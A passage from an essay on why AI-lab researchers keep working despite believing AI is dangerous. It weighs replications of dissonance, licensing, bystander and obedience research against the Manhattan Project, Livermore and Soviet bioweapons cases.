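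Another way to test a reason for staying is to ask whether it would apply at a worse company. If a researcher says she stays because safety work is useful wherever the strongest models are, that would be just as true at a lab she considers reckless. If she would refuse to work there, her stated reason doesn't fully explain why she stays. If she says instead that her lab is unusually careful, that could stop being true.

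Some people at Anthropic seem to pass this test. Samin writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people who do capabilities work there would not do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are badly wrong, because in his view Anthropic's part in the race brings everyone's death closer, but the people he describes do have a reason that rules out some jobs. Carlsmith's own answer is mixed. He is more comfortable at Anthropic than he would be at some of its competitors, yet he thinks acquaintances at worse institutions are right to be there. These views are consistent because his main argument is about the individual job, but that argument also means a decline in Anthropic's conduct would not necessarily give him a reason to leave.

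It also helps if the person can name what would change her mind. Carlsmith says that if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wants to, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but he doesn't say how anyone would recognise it, a question that Michael Dickens, another reader, put to him. Karnofsky has been more specific. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of it. If nobody could tell what it wanted, he would ask what a pause would achieve politically. A lab would probably face the unclear case first, and his answer there makes it easy to find a reason to continue.

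### Why a sincere person can pass and still be biased

Critics can accept that someone like Carlsmith is honest and clever and does well on several of these tests, and still distrust his conclusion. He may have formed his reasons before the job offer but after he began wanting to work there. Spending years among people who admire Anthropic may lead someone to sincerely rank it above its rivals. A researcher can also name conditions for leaving and, without noticing, choose ones that will never quite be met.

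Introspection doesn't settle whether staying is a considered choice. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's essay admitted to being biased "in a ton of ways", including by a friendly social environment, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. The employee felt quite sure that owning Anthropic shares accounted for only a tiny fraction of this bias, having never noticed thinking about their value while arguing within the company for costly measures. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

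Carlsmith was more cautious about shares. He agreed that they create a real conflict of interest, because a decision for safety could cost the people who make it a lot of money, but he decided to accept them for now. His reasons included donations, freedom, security and perhaps raising children, and he said openly that he gives weight to selfish as well as altruistic values. His candour is to his credit, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The commenter who had raised the issue thought that even honourable people are prone to rationalise in ambiguous situations, and that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will rarely be obvious that human survival depends on a given decision.

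Christiano has no shares, but critics worried about him too. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that the affiliation had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with low integrity. When asked in the comments, Christiano confirmed that he had signed the company's standard departure agreement, which restricted criticism of OpenAI, and that he had never discussed it publicly. A commenter who had treated this as evidence that Christiano was unwilling to speak out found his explanation fairly reasonable.

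Elmore concludes that people should quit. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to her post that inevitable corruption didn't match his impression of the people he knew. Another reader, Jason, thought that people underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgement, and overestimate how much they influence others relative to how much others influence them. For those who join a lab anyway, he suggested living well below their salary, keeping friends outside the lab and publicly committing to leave if certain limits are crossed.

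Jason's suggestions suit the many cases in which a suspicion of bias is reasonable but unproven. Yarandi (2023) calls these "gray cases" and argues that such a suspicion can give someone a reason to investigate a belief without yet giving them a reason to drop it. A researcher who suspects herself of rationalising could write down her conditions for leaving before she accepts the job, and ask a friend who owns no shares in the company and has no colleagues there to tell her when those conditions are met.

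## Whether the psychological findings hold up

A researcher who suspects herself of rationalising is relying on psychologists' account of how people rationalise. Since about 2011, psychologists have repeated many of their field's best-known experiments with far more participants, and a good number of the effects shrank or disappeared. Many psychologists now preregister their studies, which means filing the plan before collecting data so that nobody can search the results afterwards for an analysis that shows an effect.

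Psychologists often report the size of an effect as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. If *d* is 0.3, a random person from the affected group scores higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. If *d* is 2.4, that happens more than 95 times in 100.

### Arguing for what you oppose

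In the late 1960s, dissonance researchers turned from varying participants' rewards to varying their freedom to refuse. They typically asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. The researchers expected the reminded students to move toward the essay's view. Festinger's original theory was broader, but later researchers such as Jack Brehm and Arthur Cohen treated free choice as essential.

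Vaidis and colleagues based their 2024 replication on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper. In that experiment, thirty students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote about it, ten in each of three conditions. Those who freely argued for the ban changed their minds far more than the others, with a *d* of 2.40. Social psychologists more often find effects of about 0.4, so a result that large from groups that small was suspicious even before the replication.

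The replication involved 39 laboratories in 19 countries, which recruited 4,898 students. At most of the universities, the students learned that a committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. In Bergen the proposal was harder exams, and in Tehran it was classes at six in the morning. The experimenter told one group to write arguments for the proposal. A second group was asked to do the same, but the experimenter reminded them that writing was "completely up to you" and had them sign a form. A third group, who also heard that they could refuse, suggested other topics for a future committee. Everyone had up to five minutes to write.

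After exclusions, mainly of students who had guessed the purpose or would not be at the university the next year, 3,822 remained. They gave these average answers on nine-point scales:

| Task | How free they felt to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argue for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
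| Write on other topics, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it made no significant difference to their attitudes. The *d* was −0.03, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.04, so any effect of choice in this experiment was tiny at best. Writing against their own view did shift students' attitudes, with a *d* of 0.26 compared with writing a neutral essay. But students who wrote the neutral essay also softened by nearly half a point on the nine-point scale, so arguing for the policy added only about another half point and left average support at only 2.6 out of 9.

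Even this small shift may not be dissonance reduction. Students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees might persuade themselves without feeling any discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues did find that these students felt more conflicted than those given the neutral task, at about 2.6 against 1.9 on a five-point scale. But among students who freely argued for the policy, those who reported more conflict ended up supporting it less, the opposite of what one might expect if conflict drove the change. Perhaps the students most opposed to higher fees found the essay most unpleasant and were also the hardest to persuade, which would hide any effect of discomfort.

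### The dispute over free choice

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the same data and reached a conclusion more favourable to dissonance theory. They looked at how free each student said she had felt, regardless of whether she had received the reminder. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who reported a lot of freedom changed their attitudes to match their essays.

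This looks like what the theory predicts, but it is only a correlation. Students were randomly assigned to get the reminder or not, so the two groups should have been alike in every other way. How free they felt was not randomly assigned. A student whose parents can barely pay her fees may feel forced into the task and keep hating the policy, while a richer classmate may feel free because he hardly minds either way, and his opinion may shift. Feeling free and changing one's attitude would then go together without one causing the other.

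Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, gave much the same reply on behalf of the replication team. They also pointed out that students who wrote the neutral essay became less favourable to the policy if they felt freer, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones raised another objection. Students told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case both groups would change their attitudes. Sleegers and colleagues answered that nine earlier studies had reported even higher freedom ratings in their low-choice groups, yet the results had still been interpreted as support for the theory. The reminder also raised the average feeling of freedom by two points. If more freedom steadily produces more change, some difference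 should have appeared among thousands of students. The objection therefore holds only if there is a threshold above which extra freedom adds nothing, and researchers have never agreed that there is one.

In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the Harmon-Joneses also argued that one failed replication counts for little against thousands of experiments. They asked why anyone would repeat a study from a paper in which only one of the two experiments had worked. That is a fair complaint about the choice of study, but it hardly makes the older literature look more reliable. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 earlier studies in which participants wrote essays and researchers varied how much choice they had about it. The median study had 13.5 people per condition, and none was preregistered. An 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology requires 86 people per condition,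 which none of the studies had. Hundreds of small experiments can mislead if researchers mostly publish the ones that work.

The Harmon-Joneses' most surprising evidence is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also shifted its attitudes to fit what it had written, and did so more when given a choice. They suggest that this tendency must have come from people, but it could also have come from the many textbooks that describe dissonance experiments.

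Research on the "meat paradox", the fact that many people care about animals but also eat them, looks more reliable. People can ease the conflict by deciding that "ethical meat" does no real harm. FORRT's overview of dissonance research, which Vaidis helped to write, reports that a registered replication by Jacobs and colleagues in 2024 supported work on this paradox. Eating meat is also a closer match for working at a frontier lab than writing an essay about tuition fees, because a meat-eater enjoys the habit, repeats it for years and has a motive to think well of it.

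Dissonance theory can support the modest claim that some AI researchers feel a conflict and that some of their beliefs may shift towards what they do. Its more precise predictions deserve much less trust. The theory suggests that someone with four job offers will feel more dissonance because she was free to refuse, but freedom to refuse did not matter in the 39 laboratories' results. The prediction that a high salary leaves people's fears intact is also less reliable. The laboratories did not test it directly, because they did not vary pay, but it depends on the same idea that an outside excuse removes the need to change one's mind.

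The finding about essays may be more useful. An employee who drafts her company's case for a launch may end up liking the launch slightly more, and a colleague who spends the week writing about how AI could kill everyone may end up slightly more afraid. So labs that employ people to write about catastrophic risk could be keeping some of their staff worried. Neither writer is necessarily being irrational, because people who look for arguments can find good ones.

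### The flood that did not come

*When Prophecy Fails* did as much as any experiment to make dissonance famous. In 1954 Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She expected aliens to rescue her followers just before a flood devastated North America on 21 December. Neither came. According to the book, the group decided that their own goodness had saved the world, and began eagerly seeking converts, which they had hardly done before.

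Historical records contradict much of this. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin's follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, wrote to editors, and Martin sent her messages to anyone interested. The psychologists' notes from before the deadline describe "real proselytizing" of five teenagers. The psychologists also seem to have counted similar events differently. *When Prophecy Fails* tre

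ats as a curiosity a call in early December from a cemetery-plot salesman, who heard about the prophecy for over an hour, but it presents a 90-minute lecture to an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as an example of the group's technique for winning converts.

The psychologists also took part in the events they were studying. Martin's followers came to revere Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the aliens failed to appear, he belittled Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken begged for help with his failing faith. Laughead, who had just lost his job over his beliefs, told him "I've cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt". Martin did not write the message saying that the world had been spared until Riecken had gone back in and announced ecstatically that his doubts were gone.

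Laughead was trying to comfort a man he looked up to, who had asked him for comfort, so his words may not show dissonance, even though they sound like a textbook case and like something a researcher who has given ten years to AI might say. Kelly found that the group soon broke up, Martin recanted and the belief in her prophecy disappeared. Studies of other groups with failed prophecies, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, also generally found less recruiting afterwards, or at least no surge.

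Defenders of the theory accept some of this. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief for *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the study had ethical problems, but that Kelly had paid too little attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened. Kelly doesn't count this as persistence, because a general belief in aliens is not the belief that failed. The Harmon-Joneses add that Festinger specified five conditions for a belief to intensify and never said it would last forever. They cite a study in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then believed in his divinity more strongly. This is some evidence, but the readers decided for themselves whether to accept the article, so the study has the same weakness as the reanalysis of free choice.

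Kelly's work removes the most vivid reason to expect AI researchers to cling harder to their optimism as evidence of danger accumulates, though it doesn't refute dissonance theory, which had other support. It also makes Yoshua Bengio look less exceptional. He gave up a comfortable belief when ChatGPT contradicted it, and Martin's followers apparently did something similar within weeks.

### Moral licensing

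The evidence for moral licensing is weaker than it first looked. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, by Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg (2015), combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average *d* of 0.31, a small effect but one that would be worth knowing about. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that studies that failed to find the effect were less likely to be published. The average study also had only about 80 people, while reliably detecting an effect of 0.31 takes about 165 in each group.

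In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott tried to correct the estimate for failed studies that were never published. One statistical method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another put it at about zero. The methods make different assumptions about which results go unpublished, and neither is reliable enough to settle the matter. Blanken and her colleagues had themselves tried three times, with preregistered plans, to repeat a study in which people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity, and failed each time. Jan Urban and colleagues also failed three times to show that buying environmentally friendly products makes people cheat.

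Part of the explanation may be whether anyone is watching. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Amanda Rotella and colleagues (2025) found a moderate effect across studies in which others could see what participants did, and a very small one where nobody could. In Monin and Miller's third experiment, by contrast, credentials seemed to work even when the second experimenter didn't know about them, but that experiment had only 30 participants.

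If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing is mostly about reputation. People who have shown that they are good expect others to judge their next act more kindly. That could still matter at a frontier lab, where safety papers, pledges and warnings are mostly public. An executive might release a risky model more readily because he expects the safety team's work to protect him from criticism. But this doesn't show that he feels no guilt. There is very little evidence that a researcher privately feels entitled to do dangerous work because she did safety work last year, and nobody should diagnose this in a particular person.

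### Bystanders

The bystander effect has held up much better. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect was moderate, at about 0.35. It was weaker when the emergency was dangerous, when an attacker was present and when helping could get the helper hurt. Danger makes the need for help clearer, and in a fight other bystanders are useful as allies.

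Richard Philpot and colleagues studied bystanders outside the laboratory in *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), using security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts, for example by stepping between the people fighting or pulling one away. The more bystanders there were, the more likely somebody was to help.

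The two findings are compatible because a victim needs only one helper. If a lone bystander helps half the time and each of ten bystanders helps only 20% of the time, at least one of the ten will help about 89% of the time. So the footage is good news for victims of street violence, but it doesn't show that people in crowds feel as responsible as people alone.

A company with thousands of employees should likewise be almost certain to produce somebody who speaks out, but that is weak evidence that the rest feel responsible. AI also lacks the features that weaken the bystander effect, since there is no visible victim, the danger is disputed, and anyone who objects may look foolish if nothing happens. Unlike most street bystanders, however, colleagues know each other and can talk for months and agree to act together.

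Most of this research, though, is about people who fail to help, not people who cause harm. The most relevant evidence on causing harm is still Bandura's experiment with shared punishment and Milgram's side task, and both have far less support. It is therefore reasonable to think that working at a large company makes people slower to object, but much less certain that it makes them more willing to do harm.

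### Obedience and belief in the project

Nobody can ethically repeat Milgram's full procedure, but psychologists have repeated parts of it. In 2009 Jerry Burger stopped the experiment after 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. He found that 70% of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues ran a similar study in Poland in 2017, and 72 of 80 people pressed all ten buttons they were asked to press. The behaviour seems real, but psychologists still disagree about why people do it.

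Milgram thought that obedient participants handed responsibility to the experimenter and came to see themselves as instruments of his wishes. Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who pooled Milgram's results) and Stephen Reicher, who later studied obedience, think he misread them. They argue that people continue because they identify with the scientist and believe his project is worthwhile, and stop when they identify more with the victim. Haslam and Reicher call this engaged followership.

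The best evidence for this is that direct orders worked poorly, when they should have worked best if people were simply obedient. Milgram's experimenter had set replies for participants who hesitated. An early one was that the experiment required them to continue, and the last was that they had no other choice. In Burger's study, nobody who got as far as the last reply went on. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney later asked people to attach insulting words to increasingly likeable groups in an online task. Participants kept going longer when told that the experiment required it than when told they had no choice.

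But the online task was far milder than shocking a screaming man. Participants who reached the last reply in Burger's study had also resisted the earlier ones, so they were the most reluctant people in it. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz (2017) examined recordings of Milgram's participants explaining themselves immediately afterwards. The most common explanation from those who had obeyed was that they thought the learner wasn't really being harmed. Trust in a respectable institution would explain that at least as well as enthusiasm for its project.

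On Milgram's own reading, his results support the view that nobody in a large organisation feels responsible. If Haslam and Reicher's account of engaged followership is right, an AI lab employee who works until midnight may feel responsible, and proud of it, because she thinks a careful company has to reach superintelligence first. She resembles someone making a considered choice, though she may have adopted the mission without examining it. She would probably also respond better to appeals to the mission than to orders, and work less hard if she stopped believing that her lab was careful.

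With the kind of trust that Hollander and Turowetz heard about, an employee could believe that superintelligence is extremely dangerous in general and still assume that the people in charge would never release this particular model if it were unsafe. She would only have to believe that someone competent had checked, which requires neither obedience nor much zeal.

### From minutes to years

Students in these experiments spent between a few minutes and an hour on a task they would never have to repeat, while a pretraining researcher may spend ten years on her work. Psychologists can't assume that the laboratory effects grow in proportion to the time spent, and there are good reasons to think that the extra time strengthens some effects and weakens others.

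Dissonance could be stronger in an AI lab than in the experiments. The student who wrote in favour of higher fees had nothing to lose by continuing to oppose them, but the researcher has a career, a mortgage and friends at work. The conflict also lasts longer. Sleegers and colleagues were responding to the suggestion that a short task before the essay might have spoiled the effect by making the conflict seem less important. They asked when anyone would experience dissonance in real life if that were enough, since people are always doing chores such as washing dishes. Part of the answer is that a lab employee who forgot the conflict over lunch would face it again on returning to work.

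Time also lets people correct themselves. A researcher can read opposing arguments, sleep on the question or ask a friend, which a student given five minutes in an experiment cannot do, and she may know the literature on bias. She can also resign instead of changing her mind, so the researchers who remain after ten years may look untroubled only because the troubled ones have left.

Extra time should mostly help bystanders act, since hesitation alone rarely lasts for years. But a career doesn't force a decision the way an emergency does, so a worried employee can keep putting off objecting until after the next launch.

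There is little evidence on whether licensing fades within hours or accumulates over a lifetime. In *Morality in Everyday Life*, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2014) had about 1,250 adults report good and bad deeds by smartphone for three days. People who had done something good earlier in the day were slightly more likely to do something bad later. The study is closer to ordinary life than most, but the good deeds weren't randomly assigned, and an effect seen within a day may not hold over a career.

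Belief in a project probably matters more in a career than in a laboratory experiment. Milgram's volunteers had answered an advertisement and met the experimenter that day. AI companies and their employees have usually chosen each other, often because the employees care about the company's mission. The employees then spend years among people who also care about it.

The most awkward difference is that events rarely prove an AI researcher wrong. Dorothy Martin's followers expected a flood by a specific date, and on 22 December they could see that it had not come. A researcher whose estimate of the risk has slipped from 10% to 1% will see harmless releases whichever figure is right, because even at 10% things usually go well.

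## What weapons scientists later said about their own reasoning

Events rarely prove an AI researcher wrong, but they took away many physicists' main reason for building the atomic bomb. They had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In late 1944 American intelligence learned that the German effort had failed, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. Almost everyone at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, kept working, and several later tried to explain why.

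### After Germany's defeat

Richard Feynman was a graduate student at Princeton when Robert Wilson asked him to join the atomic bomb project. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled that he refused and went back to his thesis, but after about three minutes he began to pace and think about Hitler having the bomb. By four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk and was doing calculations.

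Richard Feynman decided quickly to work on the atomic bomb, because he feared Germany would build one first. In BBC Horizon's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981), he said that what he did "immorally" was to forget that reason. When Germany fell, it never occurred to him to reconsider: "I simply didn't think, okay?" In a 1975 talk, he explained that people start for a good reason, work very hard and enjoy it, and then stop thinking. By his own account, he failed to revisit his decision, rather than deciding that the bomb was harmless or finding an excuse for building it.

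Wilson, who became head of the laboratory's research division, gave a similar account in the 1981 documentary *The Day After Trinity*. He said he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was beaten, and he could not understand why he hadn't. But leaving "simply was not in the air", and he compared himself and his colleagues to automatons. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and the younger brother of the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, said that hatred of fascism had driven most of the work, but that nobody slowed down after Germany surrendered.

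In early 1945, Robert Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", as the scientists called the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982), Wilson recalled that the group asked why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer replied that governments were about to set up the United Nations, and that if they didn't know about the bomb, they would be planning the peace in ignorance. The group agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

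In the interview Wilson described this conclusion as a rationalisation. It looks like one, because the group found a new reason for the same conclusion as soon as the old one failed. The argument's deadline also passed when delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test, yet the work continued. Still, the argument had some merit. The group suspected that the army would keep an untested bomb secret after the war, and thought that if they could build one, so could anybody else.

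### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left the Manhattan Project. According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to quit on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat said that he thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to push the idea out of his mind. When war broke out, he decided that the only way to stop Hitler using a bomb was to have one too, and he said this argument let him "still [his] conscience". He reached Los Alamos in early 1944, saw how enormous the effort was, and realised that the Germans were very unlikely to manage it. He stayed, unhappily, in case they found a shortcut. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue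 the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed until he learned, late that year, that the Germans had given up on building a bomb.

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and wanted to put off the debate until the war was over. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

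None of these reasons depends on the bomb being harmless, so they don't support the view that people come to see their work as safer than it is. Leaving the decision to others is displacement of responsibility, and waiting for the test result only postpones the moral question.

Robert Oppenheimer described the same postponement in 1954, at the hearing that ended his access to government secrets. He said that when people see something "technically sweet", they build it first and argue over its use only once it works. He was explaining why American scientists had become more willing to build the hydrogen bomb once they had a good design, but he said the same had been true of the atomic bomb. Scientists have the most control over an invention before it works, however, and the army destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after the first atomic test. Oppenheimer also had a motive for putting it this way,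 because his accusers found his earlier opposition to the hydrogen bomb suspicious, and an objection based on poor designs sounded more innocent than one based on politics.

### What secrecy hid

In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), Groves wrote that he wanted people to understand their own part of the work and nothing else. According to the Nuclear Museum, he forbade workers to discuss their jobs with anyone except designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

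Los Alamos was more open. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings. In the American Institute of Physics interview *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960), he said that without open discussion the scientists might never have worked out how to set off a plutonium bomb. Openness also exposed the danger of radioactive fallout, which had been nobody's job to consider. The chemist Joseph Hirschfelder predicted it, and the others were able to take some precautions.

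So the scientists who stopped thinking about the purpose of their work knew what it was. Feynman's story about the army technicians under him suggests that knowing the purpose can even make people more eager. At first, nobody told the technicians what the numbers in their calculating machines meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Then Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb. They began working at night and inventing shortcuts, and finished nine problems in three months. Some of the gain came from running several problems at once, but Feynman credited mostly the explanation. This fits Haslam and Reicher's idea that people work hardest for a project they believe in.

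Secrecy mattered more for what it hid about colleagues. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Decades later, Wilson said he did not know of anybody who had suggested leaving or had left. By concealing Rotblat's reasons, security officers had helped keep the idea of leaving from spreading. His colleagues never saw him refuse, and in Milgram's experiments, seeing two partners refuse led most people to stop.

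### The Chicago petition and poll

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had developed the reactors that made plutonium, did reconsider. Most of their urgent work was over by 1945, so they had more time to think than Wilson and his colleagues at Los Alamos, who were working nights and weekends.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who led the petition effort, reminded colleagues in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945) that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans could have been killed for protesting. The scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. He added that the scientists' responsibility was greater because the public knew nothing about the bomb. Szilard told his readers that there was nobody else to speak up, whereas Darley and Latané's students could assume that somebody else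 had gone for help.

*A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, has 70 signatures, including those of Szilard, the physicist Eugene Wigner, the director of the biology division, several junior chemists and a technician. The signers asked the president not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. They also warned that a country that used the bomb first might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition* (1945). Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date each had left the project. Gene Dannen, who publishes the documents, thinks the lists were for retaliation, which would mean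 that Szilard had underestimated the risk to the signers.

That same week the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled the staff on behalf of his superior, Arthur Compton. Each person put the number of one option into an envelope. About two thirds of the academic staff whom Daniels set out to poll took part, and Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

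| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
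| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Although 83% wanted a demonstration of some kind, 87% chose an option that eventually allowed full military use. The most popular option is also hard to interpret, because a "military demonstration" could mean exploding a bomb over an empty bay or over a naval base. In June, Szilard and others had called for a demonstration in a report, but a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, rejected the idea. The panel wrote that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the Nuclear Museum.

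The petition and the poll date from before Hiroshima, so they show better than any memoir that some scientists were thinking about the morality of the bomb at the time. But neither mentioned the possibility of stopping work. An AI researcher could similarly argue for a careful release without asking whether her lab should train the model.

### Believing in deterrence at Livermore

People went on designing nuclear weapons for decades after the Second World War, which wartime urgency can't explain. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied designers in the late 1980s at Livermore, the weapons laboratory in California. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons, so he had good reason to expect the designers to be in denial. He could not watch classified work, but he lived in the town, interviewed the laboratory's staff and joined in their social life.

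In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson describes weapons scientists with varied politics, including many churchgoers and some liberals, who were willing to discuss the ethics of their jobs. Most believed that they designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them, which Gusterson calls the laboratory's central axiom. Some thought their work was more ethical than designing conventional weapons, which armies do use. Gusterson did not think the scientists were simply in denial. He thought psychologists who said so had assumed that any healthy person would be as frightened of nuclear weapons as the critics were.

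According to Gusterson, new recruits learned the axiom from colleagues and became full members of the community by taking part in nuclear tests. A designer might spend years on a device and then see it behave as she had predicted, which made the weapons, and therefore deterrence, feel reliable. Festinger's foreman picked up his new opinions in much the same way. Gusterson noticed that anti-nuclear activists had also learned their feelings from one another.

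In *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen compared people who worked on nuclear weapons with doctors who took part in the Holocaust. They thought the two groups shared some of the same psychology, though they did not consider them morally equal, since the weapons designers hoped to prevent a slaughter.

One of their ideas is psychic numbing, a reduced capacity to feel, which Lifton had first described in survivors of Hiroshima. A numbed designer knows how far the fire would spread but does not picture anyone in it. Frank Oppenheimer's memory of August 1945 fits this well. When the loudspeaker announced that the bomb had devastated Hiroshima, his first thought was "thank God it wasn't a dud". Before the sentence was over, the thought of the dead horrified him. He said he didn't think he had really considered "all those flattened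 people" until then. He had known the bomb would kill people, since he and his colleagues had often discussed demonstrating it somewhere uninhabited.

The other idea, doubling, is a more extreme form of psychological compartmentalisation. A person forms a second self that works as if it were complete, with its own loyalties and conscience. Lifton had used the idea to explain how a doctor at Auschwitz could send people to the gas chambers and be a kind father at home.

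Gusterson's evidence counts against doubling at Livermore, because the designers did not need one set of values at work and another at home, and could defend deterrence in either place. Numbing is harder to rule out, since someone can have a good argument for a weapon and still never imagine its victims. The designers' belief in deterrence could also have been sincere, shared and coherent and still been wrong.

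### The Soviet bioweapons programme

Ken Alibek worked under much stricter control than anyone at Livermore. He trained as a doctor and became second in command of Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union while posing as a civilian drugs organisation. He led the development of a more powerful anthrax weapon. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. After moving to the United States, Alibek wrote a memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), with Stephen Handelman. It describes cover stories, constant KGB supervision, and staff who knew only their own part of the work.

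He could reconcile this with his medical training because he believed the United States had a secret programme too. His superiors told him the Americans had lied about closing theirs in 1969. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of a weapons programme. He resigned soon afterwards.

Alibek apparently kept his moral standards but reasoned from a false belief, which he held until secrecy no longer kept him from checking it. Feynman knew the relevant fact but did not act on it. But Alibek's account also suits him. He was writing for readers in the country he had once prepared to attack, and it was easier to tell them that his superiors had deceived him than that he had enjoyed the rank and the science. The Soviet Union was also collapsing when he resigned, so leaving was less dangerous than it would have been five years earlier.

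### How well the comparison with AI holds

Frontier labs differ from all three of these programmes in ways that affect which explanations carry over.

| | Manhattan Project | Livermore, 1980s | Soviet bioweapons | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy or rival | Germany, then Japan | The Soviet Union | The United States | Other companies, and China |
| Who was in charge | The US Army | A university under a government contract | The Soviet state | Private companies |
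| Secrecy | Strict, but looser inside Los Alamos | Secret designs, known purpose | Strict, with cover stories | Trade secrets, known purpose |
| Pay | Modest | Comfortable | Privileged by Soviet standards | Often very high |
| Freedom to leave | Yes for civilians, no for soldiers | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| Did builders think success could kill everyone? | Hardly any | Only if deterrence failed | Not a main concern | Many do |

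The biggest difference is in the last row. Before the first test, people at Los Alamos speculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, "in which case the world disappears", as one physicist says in the documentary. The physicist Enrico Fermi took side bets on whether it would incinerate New Mexico. But theorists had worked through the problem and concluded that the atmosphere would not catch fire. Nobody has described believing, before that test, that it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. By contrast, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, putting the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

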